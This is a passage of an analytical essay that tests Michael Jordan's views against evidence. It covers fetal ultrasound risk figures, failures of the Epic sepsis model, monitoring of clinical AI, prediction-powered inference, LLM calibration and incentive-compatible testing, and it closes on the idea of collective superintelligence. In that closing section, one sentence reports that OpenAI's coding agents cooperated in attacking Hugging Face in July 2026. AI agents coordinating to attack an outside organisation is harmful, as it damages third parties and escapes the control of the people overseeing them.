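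A woman who started at about 1 in 110, roughly the risk at the age of forty, could reach the geneticist's number with the pooled ratio of 5.8. Jordan's essay doesn't give his wife's risk before the scan or name the British study, but an American study has a very similar figure. *Significance of an echogenic intracardiac focus in fetuses* (1998) followed 290 fetuses with the spots, of which 14, or 1 in 21, had an abnormal number of chromosomes. Those pregnancies included both high-risk and low-risk ones. A hospital that quoted the group's average to every patient would frighten the low-risk women for no good reason, whatever scanner it used. Using a group average in this way seems at least as likely to explain the geneticist's number as the extra pixels.

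The evidence on image quality is indirect and mixed. *Echogenic intracardiac focus* (2003) reviewed routine scans of 200 pregnancies in San Francisco and found true spots in 5.5 per cent. In another 17 per cent, ordinary parts of the heart reflected the sound brightly enough that an examiner might mistake them for spots. *Echogenic intracardiac foci detection and location in the second-trimester ultrasound* (Jones, Battaglia and colleagues, 2024) reports that a quality panel in Wales agreed with only 615 of 858 reported cases. False positives are clearly common. But *Ethnicity and other factors that may affect the prevalence of echogenic intracardiac foci* (Lim, Aptekar and colleagues, 2006) found the spots about equally often in good scans and poor ones among 1,543 patients. No direct comparison of older and newer scanners on this sign was found. In the 14 pooled studies, the rate among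 unaffected fetuses never rose above 5.7 per cent, less than half the 12.5 per cent in the illustration.

Ancestry may matter more than the machine. Oyelese and colleagues report the spots in 4 to 7 per cent of fetuses with normal chromosomes, but in as many as 25 to 30 per cent of those of Asian descent. If affected fetuses in that population show the spots no more often than the pooled rate of 24.4 per cent, finding them does not raise an Asian mother's estimated risk. Lim and colleagues found no difference between four ethnic groups, so the effect of ancestry is disputed, but a careful clinic would still want to know which women the original study examined.

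### Whether babies died needlessly

Jordan also wrote that a back-of-the-envelope calculation had convinced him that many thousands of people worldwide received the same diagnosis that day, that many of them chose amniocentesis, and that a number of babies died needlessly. He has not published the calculation, so nobody can check how many women he assumed would accept the procedure, and the estimated number of deaths depends heavily on that assumption.

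The direction of the claim is reasonable. Smith-Bindman, Hosmer and colleagues (2001), in *Second-Trimester Ultrasound to Detect Fetuses With Down Syndrome*, pooled 56 articles and concluded that offering amniocentesis on the basis of signs like this one would cause more losses than it would find cases. Sotiriadis and colleagues were less severe, calculating that losses would equal cases found for women whose prior risk was 1 in 770, if the procedure killed 0.8 per cent of fetuses. With Jordan's lower loss rate of 1 in 300, a prior risk of 1 in 500 and the pooled ratio of 5.8, amniocentesis would cause about 0.29 losses per case found. Whether those losses are needless depends partly on how parents weigh them against the information.

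The 2001 article appeared about three years before Jordan's wife had her scan. The Hospitalist's *How accurate is a second-trimester prenatal ultrasound* reports that it caused "substantial controversy" among doctors and that 88 per cent of its studies were in women at increased risk, so the article had a provenance problem of its own. Still, one of the world's best-known medical journals had published a warning against relying on the spots, and the geneticist quoted 1 in 20 anyway. Part of the failure, therefore, was that known results had not reached the clinic.

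Jordan wrote that the problem continued until it "somehow got fixed". Much of the fix was a better test, available since 2011, which screens for Down syndrome using fragments of DNA in the mother's blood. Oyelese and colleagues put its detection rate above 99 per cent and the remaining risk after a reassuring result below 1 in 10,000. Even a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise that risk only to about 1 in 3,300.

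American guidance now treats the spots as a normal variant in women with a negative screening result. *Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine Consult Series #57* (Prabhu, Kuller and Biggio, 2021) recommends no further investigation in these cases, and the society reaffirmed this in 2025. Oyelese and colleagues would usually not mention the spots at all if a detailed scan is otherwise normal. They complain that reporting practices have changed little, so some women still hear about a marker that doctors adopted for an older, weaker kind of screening.

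### Keeping track of provenance

Computer scientists call a record of where, when and from whom data came its *provenance*. Jordan wants inference systems to carry such records and to give less certain results when they apply data from the past or a distant place. A record attached to the geneticist's 1 in 20 would have included the date of the study, the model of scanner, the ages of the women and the rule for counting a bright speck as a spot. Software could then have compared these details with the patient's case and warned that two or three didn't match.

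A warning of that kind wouldn't supply the right number. Somebody would have to measure again, although in this case the measurement is easy. Nearly all fetuses are unaffected, so a clinic can estimate how often its scanner shows spots in healthy ones just by counting spots, without waiting for any births. On the illustrative figures, 200 scans would turn up about 2 cases with the old machine and 25 with the new one. A busy clinic would notice within weeks. (When the true answers are harder to get, statisticians can correct a model's predictions with a small set of careful measurements.)

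### Hospital software with the same fault

Jordan's story is an anecdote, and the scanner part may be wrong, but the kind of error he describes is well documented elsewhere. The best-known case is a model from Epic, an electronic health records company, that is used in hundreds of American hospitals. It monitors patients' records for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

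*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. When a patient who developed sepsis was compared with one who didn't, the model gave the first a higher score 63 per cent of the time. Epic's own documents reported between 76 and 83 per cent, and guessing would achieve 50. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis. It raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays, and 12 per cent of the alerts were correct.

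Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. Tuning the threshold trades missed cases against false alarms, but it can't improve the 63 per cent, because that figure depends only on how the model ranks patients. A better excuse for the company is that hospitals define sepsis differently, so part of the gap may reflect two groups measuring somewhat different things. A doctor relying on the alert would have had no way of knowing about this difference.

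In a later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that the same measure was 87 per cent when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 62 per cent when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 per cent when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Some of the model's apparent skill seems to have come from data on what staff had done because they already suspected sepsis, and such data are of little use to a doctor who doesn't yet suspect it.

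The nearest parallel to Jordan's scanner is a study of chest X-rays, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018). Zech and colleagues trained programs on images from the National Institutes of Health and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. A program trained on both sets ranked patients correctly 93 per cent of the time on new images from the same two places, but 82 per cent of the time on images from Indiana University.

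The researchers then showed that a program could identify almost perfectly which hospital an image came from. Knowing the hospital helped predict pneumonia, because 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai images showed it, against about 1 per cent of the others. Somebody who ranked the images by hospital alone would have scored 86 per cent. These were research programs, so no patient came to harm, but a hospital that bought one because of the 93 per cent score would have been badly misled.

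Google's experience in Thailand shows that guarding against this can create problems for patients. Its program checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, and its designers made it reject pictures too poor to judge. Beede and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, observed it in 11 clinics, where nurses often took the photographs in badly lit rooms. It rejected 21 per cent of the first 1,838 images. Rejecting them was probably safer than guessing, but some of the patients then had to travel to a specialist at another clinic, and some of the rejected photographs looked perfectly healthy to a nurse.

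### Who checks after installation

Hospitals can catch some of these problems early by counting alerts. When the pandemic reached the United States in 2020, the share of patients setting off Epic's sepsis alert across 24 hospitals more than doubled, from 9 to 21 per cent. The higher rate could have been correct, since hospitals had sent their healthier patients home, but a hospital can tell from a jump that size that the model is now scoring a different population. Michigan switched the alerts off that April.

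Many hospitals don't check as closely. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) found that 65 per cent of about 2,400 hospitals surveyed in 2023 had predictive models. Of those, 61 per cent had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients, and 44 per cent had tested for bias. The health department's figures for 2024 are better, with 79 per cent of hospitals using such models reporting some evaluation after installation. But all these figures are self-reported, and "some evaluation" could mean anything from one meeting to a monthly audit.

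Regulators check medical devices before companies sell them, but how to monitor them afterwards is less settled. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, linked 60 of 950 AI-enabled devices to 182 recalls, about 43 per cent of which came within a year of authorization. In September 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices in the United States, asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use, including how to detect a decline when patients or practices change. In January 2026 it revised its guidance to leave more decision-support software outside active oversight. The FDA is still asking how to measure a decline, which lends some weight to Jordan's complaint.

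### Is there really no engineering discipline?

In his 2018 essay, Jordan applies his bridge comparison to medical failures like these. In the 2025 paper, he names Maxwell's equations as the foundation of electrical engineering and Schrödinger's equation as the foundation of chemical engineering. He adds that modular designs let outsiders help regulate both fields.

Chemical engineering was well established before its supposed foundation, Schrödinger's equation, was published in 1926. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology began teaching the subject in 1888, and over the next few decades engineers learned to break a plant down into standard steps such as distillation and filtration, and to try a process in a small pilot plant before building a large one. They had plenty of chemistry to draw on, but not that equation. So the lack of a Maxwell's equation for AI is a poor reason to think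 that a discipline has to wait. Jordan's remark to Hanson about chemical plants suggests that he agrees.

Good equations also don't prevent the kind of error made in the ultrasound case. In 1940 the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State twisted apart in a moderate gale, four months after it opened. Its designer was a leading expert using an advanced theory. But engineers had tested that theory on heavier and stiffer bridges, and he applied it to an unusually light and narrow one without noticing that the difference mattered. Engineers responded by testing models of new bridges in wind tunnels.

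Bridge builders have a large advantage, because steel behaves much the same in Michigan and in Thailand. Patients differ from one hospital to the next, and doctors may change their behaviour once a model is running. Engineers of inference systems can't expect fixed values like those for the strength of steel, so they will have to keep measuring after the system is built, more than a bridge engineer does.

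The strongest case against Jordan is that people already know how to catch this kind of failure. Statisticians have long insisted on testing a model on patients from outside the place where it was developed, as the Michigan team did. In 1924 Walter Shewhart, a physicist working on telephone equipment, invented the control chart, which sets limits around the normal variation in a process and raises an alarm when a count falls outside them. In the illustrative figures, a clinic with the old scanner would expect about 2 cases of white spots in every 200 scans and set its upper limit at about 6. The new scanner's 25 cases would set off the alarm in the first batch.

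Software engineers contribute version records and automatic tests, so a hospital can see what changed and go back to the earlier version. Under guidance the FDA finalized in December 2024, a manufacturer can now get advance approval for planned changes to an AI-enabled device if it sets out how it will test them. Together, these methods would have caught most of the failures in this section, so Jordan's premise that the discipline is missing is too strong.

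Nobody seems to have the job of using existing methods to check whether a risk estimate holds in a new setting. The British researchers couldn't know which scanner a Californian hospital would buy ten years later. The scanner's manufacturer had no particular reason to read their study, and the geneticist's job was to advise patients. All of them could have done good work and the couple would still have received the wrong number. A licensed engineer signs a bridge's drawings and is responsible for them, but nobody has that responsibility for a risk estimate taken from a journal and used in a clinic, or for a sepsis score that a hospital adopts without testing it. A law could require a local test and make a named person responsible for it, and hospitals could comply without any new science.

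Jordan would probably reply that this doesn't scale. He was asking for a medical system that could judge the relevance of data from all over the world without a trained person working through every case, and keeping a control chart for each of ten thousand predictions would take many trained people. Language models make this harder, because a chart needs something definite to count. A pregnant woman who asks a chatbot about white spots on a scan may get an answer shaped by a 1998 page that treats them as a warning or by a 2021 guideline to ignore them. The model keeps no record of which passages shaped its answer. A chatbot that looks up and cites documents can at least show her the date, but she would still have to know that the date matters.

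## Methods for reliable inference among people with different interests

In his 2025 paper, Jordan describes how he would turn a warning about old or distant data into a number people can rely on. He wants to build the new discipline from three ways of thinking. *Computational thinking* covers the ideas programmers use to build large systems, such as dividing a program into modules. *Inferential thinking* means reasoning from cases one has seen to cases one hasn't. *Economic thinking* deals with people who have their own goals and change their behaviour to suit the rules.

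Jordan explains inference by comparing two databases. A bank that wants its clients' average balance only has to add and divide, because every client is in the table. A hospital that asks whether a treatment works wants to know about its next patient, who isn't in the table, while the patients already in it may have died. Someone therefore has to consider how those patients got into the table and whether the new one resembles them.

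Universities already teach computation, inference and economics in pairs. Machine learning joins computation to inference, econometrics joins inference to economics, and algorithmic game theory joins economics to computation. In 2015, Jordan and his colleagues at Berkeley designed a first-year course, Data 8, that blends computing with inference and now has more than 1,500 students each semester. To judge whether a treatment worked, the students pool the results of treated and untreated patients, shuffle them, split them into two new groups and measure the gap between them. If a thousand shuffles rarely produce a gap as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for it. Jordan would like to add economics to such a course.

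Each field has also concentrated on a different kind of uncertainty. Statisticians mostly study sampling, economists study information asymmetry, and computer scientists have developed ways to track provenance. All three kinds of uncertainty can affect a website's prediction of how long a used car will last. The site may have records for only a few cars of the same model, the seller may not have mentioned a rattle, and the records may come from a country where nobody salts the roads in winter. Many more records from the same country would make up for the small sample, but they wouldn't reveal the rattle or show how quickly cars rust on salted roads.

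### Correcting predictions with a few measurements

In an example with invented numbers, a group of hospitals wants to know what share of its chest X-rays show pneumonia. A program has scored 10,000 X-rays from 0 to 1, and the average score is 0.30. The hospitals can afford to have a panel of specialists read another 400, chosen at random from the same supply, and the program scores these too. The panel marks each X-ray 1 for pneumonia or 0 for no pneumonia, and its marks are on average 0.05 lower than the program's scores for those 400.

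*Prediction-powered inference*, which Jordan developed with four colleagues at Berkeley, combines the two sets. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) begins with the case of an average. If f is the program's score and Y is the true answer, the estimate is the average of f over the N = 10,000 unread X-rays, plus the average of Y − f over the n = 400 that the panel has read. Here that is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. Scores that are too high raise the first average and lower the second by the same amount, so on average the error cancels, however inaccurate the program is.

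The margin of error comes from standard statistics. The variance of an average is the variance of a single case divided by the number of cases, and the variances of independent quantities add up. The variance of the estimate is therefore:

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

If Var(f) is 0.15 and Var(Y − f) is 0.04, the variance of the estimate is 0.000015 + 0.0001 = 0.000115. The 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times the square root of that, or 0.021. Using only the panel's readings would give a variance of Var(Y)/n, where Var(Y) = 0.1875.

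| Illustrative figures | Estimate | 95 per cent margin |
|---|---|---|
| Program's scores alone | 0.30 | ± 0.008 |
| Scores corrected with 400 readings | 0.25 | ± 0.021 |
| 400 readings alone | near 0.25 | ± 0.042 |

The naive method has the smallest margin but gives the least accurate estimate, and its interval, from 0.292 to 0.308, lies entirely above the corrected one. Using only the panel, the hospitals would need about 1,630 readings to match the corrected margin. Another million program scores would hardly narrow the corrected margin, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 400 readings. If the program were worse, with an error variance of 0.20 instead of 0.04, the corrected margin would be 0.044, and the hospitals would do slightly better to use the panel alone.

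*A Unified Framework for Inference with General Missingness Patterns* (2025) writes the same estimate in a form that may be easier to understand. Suppose the panel found pneumonia in 27 per cent of its 400 X-rays, and the program's average score was 0.32 for those X-rays and 0.30 for the rest. Pneumonia was probably slightly more common in the 400 than in the rest, so the hospitals should subtract two percentage points and report 25 per cent.

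Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that survey statisticians have long used this formula, known as the difference estimator. They extended the approach to medians, regressions and other quantities, and made it work with a program whose inner workings nobody understands. This fits Jordan's view that engineers can often build reliable systems around a model without looking inside it.

Their best-known example uses AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding program. Biologists wanted to know whether certain chemical changes to proteins are more common in disordered regions, which are stretches with no fixed shape. When the researchers treated AlphaFold's predictions as measurements, the interval for the strength of the link was far too narrow and much too high. To show that the link existed, they needed 799 measured cases without the predictions and 316 with the corrected predictions. (Jordan's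 2025 paper describes the difficult proteins as having "quantum fluctuations", but the experiment was about disordered regions.)

Across six such examples, including galaxies, deforestation and incomes, the method reduced the number of measurements needed by 15 to 60 per cent. The researchers already had the true answers and hid most of them for the test. This is a fair check of the mathematics, but it doesn't show that a hospital could get 400 good readings at a price it would pay. Choosing carefully what to measure can reduce the number of measurements further. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) returns to the AlphaFold problem and uses the predictions to choose which proteins to measure. This required over 75 per cent fewer measurements than ignoring the predictions, and 20 to 25 per cent fewer than correcting them from a random sample.

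### When the measured cases are the wrong ones

The correction can fail if the hospitals measure the wrong patients. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) warn against checking a program on its own training examples, because the resulting intervals are too narrow. A harder problem arises when the reason for measuring a case is related to the answer. If doctors send the panel mostly patients they are worried about, the panel's readings will make pneumonia look more common than it is. Song and colleagues note that every method then gives biased results, including the plain average that ignores the program.

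*Distribution-free predictive inference with instrumental variables* (2026) calls reliable prediction "essentially impossible" in this situation unless the statistician has more information, such as an *instrument*, which affects who is measured without affecting the answer. A lottery for appointments with the panel might serve, since winning an appointment doesn't affect whether someone has pneumonia.

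This limit matters for many of the decisions Jordan cares about. A bank learns whether people repay the loans it grants, but not whether the people it rejected would have repaid. It could find out by lending to a random few of them, but that would cost money and its regulator might object. A parole board would find it even harder to defend releasing a random few of the prisoners it would otherwise keep. In these cases true answers are scarce because of the decisions themselves, so a better formula can't supply them.

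Jordan also sees the method as a way to keep sellers of AI models honest. A company that expects its customers to check its predictions against local measurements has less reason to slant them. That seems right if the company can't tell which cases the customers will check. If it can, it could supply accurate predictions for those 400 X-rays and slanted ones for the other 10,000, and the correction would not detect the slant.

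### A margin for one patient

A patient cares more about her own case than about the average. *Conformal prediction* puts a margin around a single prediction, again without any assumption about how the program works. Suppose a program predicts how long people will stay in hospital. The hospital takes 99 past patients whose records were not in the program's training data and works out how many days off each prediction was. The 90th smallest of the 99 errors is four days. When the program predicts seven days for the next patient, the hospital tells her to expect between three and eleven.

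The guarantee depends on the patients being *exchangeable*, which means that the hospital can learn nothing about their errors from the order in which the 100 patients arrived. The new patient's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest, so the interval has at least a 90 per cent chance of being right.

That figure is an average over patients. If seven patients in eight have a common illness and their intervals are right 94 per cent of the time, the hospital would reach 90 per cent overall even if the intervals for everybody else were right only 62 per cent of the time. The guarantee also fails if a new treatment shortens stays, because the new patients are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. Jordan's ultrasound story involves the same kind of change, and conformal prediction wouldn't have helped unless somebody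 had collected cases from the new scanner.

### Whether language models have error bars

On Schrepel's podcast, Jordan said that language models have no error bars. He was more careful in his 2025 paper, writing that current models make "little use of any explicit notion of uncertainty" and that they seem to reason about uncertainty partly because the people who wrote their training text did so.

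Taken literally, the podcast claim is wrong. An LLM computes a probability for every word it might produce next. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that the spread of these probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than the confidence a model states in words. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of several models contains well-calibrated information about their accuracy. (A forecaster is *calibrated* if about 70 per cent of the things she calls 70 per cent likely turn out to be true.) The models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to this information, but the researchers narrowed the gap by reading the internal estimate and steering the output to match it.

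Most users see only the words a model produces, and Jordan's case is much stronger for these. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, small models with three to nine billion parameters output nearly full confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not their answers are correct.

Larger models vary a lot in how well their stated confidence matches their results. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 leading models using the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Guessing among four options with 25 per cent confidence each time would score 0.1875. Some models clearly beat that figure, but several did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, about the same as a model that always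 gives 100 per cent confidence and is wrong on 37 per cent of the questions. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, so buyers can't assume that a more capable model will state its confidence more accurately.

Unsolved mathematics problems are a harder test because a model can't have memorized the answers. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open problems that it rated itself at least 50 per cent likely to settle, and give a probability for each. They dropped 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the other 87. The model had given a problem it solved a higher probability than one it didn't about 71 per cent of the time. Epic's sepsis model scored 63 per cent at Michigan on the same measure. A model can rank problems well and still be badly calibrated, since adding 20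 points to every probability would leave the ranking unchanged.

Engineers can also add error bars from outside the model. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper otherwise close to Jordan's view, mentions rescaling a model's probabilities using questions with known answers, or wrapping the model in a conformal procedure, which could return a list of possible answers long enough to include the right one 90 per cent of the time. A hospital could do this for drug interactions, using a few hundred past questions that pharmacists have answered. It would be much harder for a public chatbot, because nobody knows whether tomorrow's questions will resemble the ones used for calibration.

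Jordan would therefore be right if he said that users shouldn't trust a chatbot's stated confidence without testing it. But in saying "no error bars," he ignores signals that engineers can already use. His complaint about the age of the data holds even if those signals are reliable, since a model could be perfectly calibrated on last year's medical questions and still confidently repeat a guideline that doctors withdrew in the spring.

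### Making a bad product a bad bet

Good statistics can produce bad decisions when the person who supplies the data wants a particular result. Suppose a company can pay $1 million to have its product tested, and a worthless product passes 5 per cent of the time. If passing is worth $50 million, a company that knows its product is worthless can expect to receive 0.05 × $50 million = $2.5 million, a profit of $1.5 million after the fee. If passing is worth $20 million, it can expect only to recover its fee, so it has no reason to take the test. The error rate is the same in both cases, but companies will submit worthless products when passing is worth $50 million.

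The usual method of hypothesis testing does nothing to discourage a company that knows its drug is a placebo from testing it. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), a textbook, makes this criticism of ordinary testing in general. In a May 2026 interview on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, Jordan treated drug discovery as a problem of incentives more than of pattern matching, and his work with three co-authors illustrates what he means.

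Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, imagine a trial that costs $10 million and passes 5 per cent of useless drugs and 80 per cent of effective ones. If approval is worth $1 billion, companies with useless drugs will apply. With 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56 per cent of the approved drugs would be useless, even though the regulator followed the usual 5 per cent rule.

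Their solution uses *e-values*. An e-value is a nonnegative number calculated from the data, and its average is at most 1 when the product is worthless. A large e-value is therefore evidence that the product works. The regulator offers a menu of licences, each of which sets how much the company may earn for each possible trial result. The company picks one before running the trial.

Bates and colleagues prove that no company with a worthless product can expect a profit from such a menu if and only if every licence on it, divided by the cost of the trial, is an e-value. If the trial costs C and the company may earn C × E, its average profit is C × (average of E − 1), which is zero or less exactly when the average of E is at most 1. In the example with a $1 million fee, a $20 million prize means that E is 20 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so its average is 1. With a $50 million prize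 the average is 2.5, so that licence doesn't qualify. *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) notes that the same average determines whether the evidence is valid and whether a company with a worthless product will want to enter.

They also prove that these menus have the best worst case for a regulator who doesn't know how many applicants have bad products. If worthless products were profitable, the harm from a flood of them could outweigh the benefit of all the good ones. If they are unprofitable, the worst that can happen is that nobody applies. A company with a good product and a simple yes-or-no trial would then choose a test whose false-pass rate equals the fee divided by the prize, or 2 per cent for the $50 million prize. The regulator doesn't need to know the size of the market, because the company has an incentive to choose the right standard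 itself.

The researchers applied a rough version of this to the FDA, assuming that a company's final trials cost $50 million. If the agency requires two successful trials, a placebo is approved about once in 1,600 attempts, and a company that submits one for a $1 billion market loses $49 million on average. If one success in two trials is enough, a placebo is approved about 5 per cent of the time, and a company with a $10 billion market gains $444 million on average. The FDA is usually stricter than that, but it approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after one trial that reached statistical significance and one that didn't.

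These figures depend heavily on the assumed costs. The economist Aleksey Tetenov did a similar calculation in 2016 and concluded that, for an average drug, a false-pass rate of up to 15 per cent would deter companies from testing placebos. Bates and colleagues got a more worrying result because they considered unusually cheap trials and unusually profitable drugs. They also left out lawsuits, insurers who refuse to pay and damage to a company's reputation, all of which make cheating less attractive.

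A more basic weakness is that these contracts assume the company knows whether its drug works. Usually it has only a rough idea, and the contract doesn't deter a company that sincerely hopes its drug works, as it would one that knows it doesn't. In the example of the $1 million test with the $20 million prize, suppose a good drug passes 80 per cent of the time. A company that gives its drug a 1 in 10 chance of being good has a 12.5 per cent chance of passing and expects a profit of $1.5 million. It and others like it will apply, and 36 per cent of their drugs that pass will be worthless.

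### Letting the company stop when it likes

Real trials go on for months, and a company may want to stop as soon as the results look good. With ordinary tests this is a well-known way to cheat, because a company that checks often enough will eventually see a lucky streak. E-values handle this better. If a seller claims that his coin favours heads, a tester can start with a score of 1 and multiply it by 1.5 for every head and by 0.5 for every tail. If the coin is fair, the average score never exceeds 1, whatever rule the seller uses to decide when to stop. Eight heads in a row would raise the score to 25.6, but the chance that a fair coin's score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long he keeps tossing.

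Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, use running scores like this to design contracts that pay out in stages. A regulator could charge a company a $1 million fee, then let it earn $10 million when its score first reaches 20 and another $50 million when it reaches 100. A worthless product has at most a 1 in 20 chance of the smaller payment and a 1 in 100 chance of the larger one. Each payment therefore costs the regulator at most $500,000 on average, so the expected total doesn't exceed the fee.

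Chugg and colleagues list other extensions, including a model by Artola Velasco and others in which the company is initially unsure whether its product works but learns more over time. Another group uses such tests to protect customers of AI services from providers that secretly switch them to a worse model. This would be a natural early use because the tests take few resources to run and the customers already have the outputs.

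Companies such as Netflix, Spotify and Adobe commonly monitor experiments as the data arrive, as do some parts of government. This is evidence for the statistical methods but not yet for the contracts, and no regulator is known to have offered a company a menu of e-values. To use such contracts, a drug agency would need legal power to limit a company's earnings according to the strength of the company's evidence, and the FDA doesn't regulate prices or profits.

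### A market for personal data

In Jordan's data market, a user gives her data to a platform in return for a service, and the platform sells the data to a third party, such as an advertiser. She gets nothing extra from the sale and loses control over what happens to the data. Jordan thinks she may leave the platform unless it promises to add random noise to the data before selling them. If a platform adds noise of about $20,000 to each person's income, a buyer learns little about any one person but can still estimate the average income of 10,000 people to within a few hundred dollars.

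In *On Three-Layer Data Markets*, Fallah, Jordan and colleagues (2024) model a data market as a game. Platforms first decide whether to open and how much noise to add to the data. The user then decides which platforms to join, the platforms set their prices, and the buyer decides whose data to buy. They solve the game backwards from the buyer's choice, since the earlier players can anticipate it. They distinguish low-cost platforms, such as Mastercard, which can cover their costs without selling data, from high-cost platforms, which need the sales to survive.

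If buyers will pay a lot for data, every platform opens and the user joins them all. Total welfare rises with the number of platforms, but the user may get none of the increase. With two platforms and a user who insists on some privacy, for example, her loss of privacy exactly cancels her benefit from the service, while the buyer gains. Jordan suggests in the 2025 paper that platforms will offer privacy because users shop around for it, but his own model implies that shopping around may not be enough and that a regulator may have to intervene.

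A complete ban on selling data is best for users only if every platform is low-cost, because otherwise the ban drives some of them out of business. If some platforms are low-cost and others are not, users do better when the government sets a minimum level of noise, provided that their data are valuable enough to buyers. They do better still if it bans sales by the low-cost platforms and sets a minimum for the others. These results help explain a common complaint about Europe's privacy law, the GDPR. Fallah and colleagues cite a study that found the number of new apps entering the market fell by half after the law took effect.

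A regulator applying the best of these rules would need to know which platforms can survive without selling data, and any profitable platform would have a reason to say that it can't. The model also assumes that everybody's preferences follow known formulas, including how much the user minds losing her privacy, which may depend on how widely the data are shared. In *Equilibria of Data Marketplaces with Privacy-Aware Sellers under Endogenous Privacy Costs* (2024), the harm to users grows with the number of buyers, so a platform that raises its price to buyers sells to fewer of them and may attract more users.

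### Paying the people who make things

Jordan also wants markets to pay creators. On Schrepel's podcast he explained how AI summaries weaken people's incentive to write for Wikipedia, and what a market that sent value back to contributors would look like. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) raise a serious economic objection to leaving this to competition. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and an AI company can easily do without the articles of one journalist who refuses to license them. They want writers, researchers and artists to bargain in large groups, protected from competition laws that might otherwise treat such groups as cartels. They haven't tested this policy, but their point about prices is hard to avoid. A market designer who wants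 creators to earn a living has to give them some bargaining power as well as a place to trade.

Jordan's main example of a better design is for recorded music. In his account of ordinary streaming, musicians upload songs and the platform collects the money from subscriptions or advertising, with little incentive to pass it on. Streaming services do pay royalties, though many musicians complain about how small they are. His alternative adds companies with brands to promote. A program recommends a song that suits a company's customers, and the company pays the musician when it uses the song. Other companies can see how the audience reacts and approach the musician themselves, so the musician has several possible buyers instead of one platform.

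United Masters, a music company, uses this design. Jordan sits on its board and advised it on the market, as he discloses in a footnote to the 2025 paper. He writes that the company has signed more than 1.5 million musicians and that brands including the NBA and Bose use their music. He also calls it a collectivist AI system that "has created jobs". But he gives no figures for what the musicians earn, and signing up with a company isn't the same as having a job. If brands bought 15,000 songs a year, each from a different musician, 99 per cent of those who had signed would sell nothing to a brand that year. To judge whether the design works better than streaming, we would need to know how much a typical musician earns from it and how that compares with the earnings of similar musicians who never joined.

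## Whether superintelligence is science fiction

Jordan makes three claims when he calls superintelligence science fiction. He thinks a language model is the product of many people's work and that users shouldn't mistake it for a single mind. He thinks machines are a long way from reasoning as people do. And he thinks governments and newspapers shouldn't give much attention to a machine that nobody has built. Someone could accept any of these claims and reject the others. For example, a government might not expect superintelligence for thirty years and still plan for it, as governments already plan for rising seas.

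### A culture or a mind

Jordan explains in his 2025 paper why a language model can seem like a person even if it is closer to a culture. When many of the writers in its training data agree about something, training turns their agreement into reusable abstractions, which "strengthen the illusion of personhood". He adds that cultures have personalities too, so a chatbot's consistent manner is poor evidence that it is a person.

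Jordan made a similar point when Brendan McCord asked him what researchers could learn from besides the brain. He imagined Martians who came to Earth looking for intelligence. They might study brains, but he thought they would also be right to call a city's food supply intelligent.

McCord could fairly reply that the food supply depends on a great many brains. A market needs farmers who watch the weather and cooks who notice that nobody is ordering the fish. Jordan's allies say much the same. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, whose fields run from political science to psychology and statistics, argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that markets and printing would be useless without individuals who can form new beliefs and goals. (Evans also wrote *How AI Fails Us* with Jordan, so the two groups aren't fully independent.)

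The Martian example also creates a difficulty for Jordan. He may be right that intelligence is collective, but that gives superintelligence one more way to arise. If millions of people with limited knowledge can together do something that none of them could plan, many limited programs might manage it too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom includes "collective superintelligence" among the forms superintelligence could take in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A thousand copies of a coding agent could divide up a job and check each other's work without being a single mind. OpenAI's agents cooperated in roughly this way when they attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

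Farrell and his co-authors take the comparison with culture further than Jordan does. They group large models with print, bureaucracies and library catalogues. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier job applicants and the people who rated the model's answers during training. They compare the chatbot's personality to Peter Rabbit, an invented character who makes information easier to pass on.

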